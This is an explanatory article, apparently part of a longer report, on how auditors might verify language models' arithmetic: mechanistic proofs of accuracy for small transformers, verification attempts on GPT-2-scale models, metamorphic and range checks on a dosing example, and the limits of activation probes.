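| This class of inputs is safe | A test of every input in the class, or a proof that covers them all | Help in choosing difficult test cases, and a few proofs about small networks |
| The model calculates by a sound method | An explanation that accounts for nearly all of the model's behaviour on the inputs in question | Good explanations of some small networks, and a partial one of GPT-J on sums below 100 |

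A model can use a sound method and still give wrong answers. GPT-J seems to add small numbers in a sensible way but gets about a fifth of the sums wrong.

### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

The strongest evidence an auditor could get from a mechanism is a mathematical proof that a network's accuracy can't be lower than some figure. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents such proofs for 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP.

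The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one, and then copies whatever it attends to. For the input 50, 12, 7, 31, nearly all the attention goes to 50, so the network outputs 50. The network can do this with only a measure of each number's size, without a circular encoding.

The network has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running it on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but the researchers wanted a shorter proof. Attention takes a weighted average, so in a network this simple, they could replace each input with simpler ones that have the same largest and last numbers. For 50, 12, 7, 31, these include 50, 12, 12, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31. If the network gets all the simpler inputs right, it must also get the original right. The researchers counted an input as correct only if they could prove the network got it right, so the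 proven share is a guaranteed minimum for accuracy.

They also tried much shorter proofs, which rely on more of the mechanism:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

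Checking only the simpler inputs takes about four million times less computation than running the networks on every input, and the proven accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. This proof leaves out about one input in 20, but the networks' answers on those inputs may still be correct. On average, the networks fail on fewer than one input in 1,000.

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they assume the worst case for each part of the network separately. Suppose one part adds 5 to the right answer's lead when the last number is odd and nothing when it is even, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 5, but such a proof adds the two worst cases and gets 0, even though they can't occur together. The researchers recovered some of this loss by separating out the portion of each part that depends on the shared number.

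Gross and colleagues had less success with small irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for them combining in the most harmful way unless someone can show otherwise. When the researchers simplified three of the network's weight matrices separately, the worst-case error in the matrices' product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. This problem would be worse in a deep network. If, for illustration, each of GPT-J's 28 layers could at most double an error, the limit on the final error would be about 270 million times the original.

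### Proofs about networks with circles

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to networks that add modulo 59. These networks have fixed attention, like the one in which Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle of the midpoint, but only by running every input, and Yip and colleagues worked out how the MLP does it.

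Each neuron responds most strongly at a particular angle on one circle, and the angle in its output weights is almost exactly twice as large. With *w* = 2π*k*/59 for frequency *k*, the neurons together approximate this integral, where φ runs once round the circle:

∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The right-hand side is two-thirds of the Clock's score for the candidate answer *c*. The network also multiplies it by the Pizza algorithm's factor for the distance between *a* and *b*. An integral is the area under a curve, and each neuron supplies one rectangle of that area. The neuron's angle determines the rectangle's height, and the size of its weights determines the width.

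This explanation gives a limit on the MLP's error without running any inputs. Because the curve's slope is never steeper than 2, the gap between the curve and a rectangle can't exceed twice the distance from the neuron's angle. Adding up these maximum gaps, plus a small allowance for angles that aren't exactly doubled, takes one pass through the neurons. For the main network's four frequencies, the proven limits were 48–70% of the integral's typical size, while the actual errors were 3–5%.

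A limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real about the MLP. But the result gives no minimum accuracy for the whole network, so an auditor couldn't use it to certify any sums. Testing the network on all 3,481 input pairs would also be easier.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) does prove minimum accuracies. It covers 100 small networks that combine reorderings of five items, a task related to modular addition. Its explanation represents each reordering as a rotation or reflection in several dimensions. The proof has four steps:

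1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Find a limit on how much the real network's scores can reduce that lead.
4. Certify every input for which the lead is larger than the limit.

In the earlier Clock example modulo 7, the right answer scored at least 1.60 higher than any wrong answer. If an auditor could prove that a real network's departures from these scores always reduce that lead by less than 1.60, the network would be right on every pair.

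All 100 networks were perfectly accurate, but the proof guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for only about half of them and 0% for the rest. The paper attributes many of the 0% results to specific ways the networks depart from the explanation. Its other proof, based on the earlier coset explanation, guaranteed 0% for every network.

This is useful evidence about whether a network uses a particular method. A failed proof can be a sign that an explanation is incomplete, even if the explanation looks convincing and the network makes no mistakes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for testing any explanation of a network's mechanism. The results also show that an explanation of one network may not apply to another with the same design and training task. But the proof had little practical value for certifying answers at this size, because it took 0.75 seconds on average, while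 running every input took only 2.20 seconds and gave the exact accuracy.

### Attempts on larger models

Proofs about larger models have so far covered narrower claims. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. The model's task was to choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. Somani proved that a small circuit in the model chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Running the prompts could have shown that too, but the proof also guarantees that small disturbances to the final activation don't change the choice.

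The circuit belongs to a modified model. Somani removed the model's normalisation steps, replaced some attention heads with short programs and retrained the parameters that read those programs' output. Earlier attempts to verify circuits found by ordinary analysis had failed, and Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". A company could in principle build a checkable arithmetic unit this way, but it could already use a calculator for that.

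In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that attention heads in ordinary GPT-2 models keep attending to the same token when the input embeddings change slightly. Earlier research had classified two heads in the smallest GPT-2 as detectors of repeated names. With a very small change to the embeddings, one head passed on all 60 test prompts and the other on only one. An auditor who checked the heads only on unaltered prompts would have missed this difference.

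These guarantees cover changes much smaller than replacing one token with another, so a similar certificate for arithmetic wouldn't show what happens when 47 becomes 48. The method is also slow, taking about 45 minutes per input in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters.

Another approach, which Gross and colleagues suggest for future work, is to estimate a network's typical behaviour instead of proving what happens in the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for simple networks by calculating the average output from the parameters, which takes less computation than running the network on random inputs. But the method works on wide, untrained MLPs with random parameters, so it can't yet estimate how often a trained model adds incorrectly.

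### Checks that don't need the mechanism

An auditor has several other ways to check numbers. The table applies five of them to the earlier example of a 20 kg child who needs 15 mg per kilogram, or 300 mg:

| Check | How it works | An error it prevents or catches | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | A program repeats the multiplication from the weight and dose the model states | 15 × 20 = 290 | An out-of-date weight |
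| Code execution | The model writes a program, and a computer does the multiplication | 15 × 20 = 290 | A wrong formula in the program |
| Range limit | The system rejects doses outside 100–500 mg | 660 mg, from reading 44 pounds as 44 kg | 240 mg, from an old weight of 16 kg |
| Metamorphic test | The auditor doubles the current weight and expects the dose to double | 240 mg, which stays the same because the model used the old weight | 100 mg, from splitting the dose into three, which correctly doubles to 200 mg |
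| Formal verification | A mathematical proof shows that the program multiplies correctly for every weight in a range | A fault that appears only at unusual weights | A weight copied wrongly into the program |

A *metamorphic test* makes a known change to the input and checks that the output changes as it should, so the auditor doesn't need to know the right answer. In the example, changing the old weight from 16 kg to 18 kg shouldn't affect the dose, so if the dose rises from 240 mg to 270 mg, the model is using the wrong weight. Rewriting "44 pounds" as "20 kg" shouldn't affect the dose either, so a different dose would reveal a unit error. Activation patching also changes one quantity and checks whether the answer changes as expected, but a metamorphic test needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

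An auditor can test every input in a class if the class is small enough. For example, a computer could test all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers with one fixed prompt. The result wouldn't necessarily apply to other prompts, since changing the wording made a large difference to Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on month questions.

If a class is too large to test completely, random tests can only put an upper bound on the error rate. After *n* tests without an error, an auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Mistral 7B made no first-digit errors on the 300 sums for which looking ahead one column is enough, which supports an error rate below about 1% for that digit. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without an error, all resembling the cases the model will be used for.

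Knowing the mechanism can make this testing more efficient. An auditor who knows that a model struggles when the tens digits add up to 9 could run 3,000 such sums, whereas 3,000 random sums would include only about 300 of them.

Formal verification can cover far more inputs than testing when an ordinary program does the calculation. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had worked on the proofs about small networks, took part.

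EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports guarantees that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failure of an assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The guarantees are limited to 239 entry points (places where a test program feeds data into a library), inputs smaller than 64 MB, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

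These proofs concern software, not Claude's own arithmetic, and a program that never crashes can still calculate the wrong dose. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely cause failures that automatic tools detect. The steroid converter that treated hydrocortisone as cortisone had such a bug. A proof could rule out this error only if someone first wrote down the correct conversion for each drug as the rule to prove.

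### What could activations add?

An internal check would be most useful if it revealed what the output leaves out, such as which of two weights in a patient's notes the model used. Researchers have shown that parts of this are possible. Probes can read numbers from a model's activations as it processes ordinary text, and Feucht and colleagues found the starting month and the number of months to add at the point where Llama 3.1 8B combines them.

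Neither result shows that a probe could identify which weight a model used to calculate a dose. The model probably encodes both weights at their own tokens, so finding them there wouldn't tell an auditor which one it used. The probe would have to read the weight where the model calculates the dose. The notes could also contain dozens of other numbers, whereas Feucht and colleagues' questions were one sentence long and had only one possible starting month.

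An auditor can already answer this question with metamorphic tests that change each weight in turn, though these take extra runs. A probe could work during the original run, which would help if the model's answers vary between runs or the extra runs are too expensive.

The hospital could also avoid the question by having the model copy the weight and the date of the measurement from the notes, and having a program calculate the dose. A pharmacist could then check the copied weight against the record. The model's descriptions of its own arithmetic can be wrong, but that wouldn't matter here, because the program would use the weight the pharmacist sees.

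Activations have been more useful for explaining why a model fails. For example, patching traced many of Llama's month errors to the step after the addition, where the model converts the resulting number to a month, so a developer would know to work on that step. A hospital that only needed correct dates could use a calendar program instead.

### Access, updates and incomplete explanations

Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, and customers of a commercial model usually receive only its output. Anthropic's researchers could trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic owns the model. An outside auditor would need similar access or have to trust the developer's measurements.

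A probe is also specific to one model. Štefánik and colleagues found very similar number encodings in several models but still trained separate probes for each of the six models whose activations they studied. Two models can arrange numbers in the same shape but along different directions in activation space. An update could change these directions too, so the auditor would have to retest the probe after each update and retrain it if its accuracy had fallen.

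The probe itself can be faulty. When Štefánik and colleagues trained probes to read months and weekdays, every error was on the first item in the list. When they reversed the list, the errors moved from January and Monday to December and Sunday, so the fault was in the probe, not the models. The choice of tool can also change the conclusion. For numbers split over several tokens, the general-purpose tool TunedLens recovered the previous token from Llama 3.2 1B's activations only about half the time, far less often than the team's sine-based probe did.

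One model can use different mechanisms for tasks that look alike. Somani's model had to match quotation marks and brackets, two tasks that follow the same rule with different symbols. The circuit for quotation marks had only three connections, but the one for brackets needed all 144 attention heads to make every choice correctly. In a much smaller model, Somani replaced attention heads with programs and then retrained the model, which regained its performance by learning a route that bypassed the programs. An auditor who monitored only the original route could miss a change like this.

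Incomplete explanations can also mislead an auditor about which inputs are risky. The Pizza formula predicts weak scores for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a circle. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the main part of the MLP's calculation follows the Pizza algorithm, but the Pizza formula explained 86% of the variation in the logits, while the Clock formula explained 98%. A weaker signal at twice the frequency makes up for the weak scores, so an auditor who knew only the Pizza formula would overestimate the risk for those pairs.

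Wording also affects readings of a model's internals. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested tools that translate activations into labelled features, similar to those used to trace addition in Claude. In five families of open models with up to about 2 billion parameters, they looked for rewordings that would disrupt the features. Replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 strongest features in place, depending on the model and tool, while rephrasing the whole sentence left only about 5 to 14. In one example, a synonym replacement changed the features from indicating a culture of bacteria to indicating workplace culture.

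Some of these changes come from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word after 21% of the single-synonym replacements. Ladner and Althoff also didn't test probes for number circles, and those probes may be more stable. But the number probes that Štefánik and colleagues trained on formulas worked poorly on ordinary text, so an auditor would need to test any such probe on differently worded versions of the same prescription or invoice.
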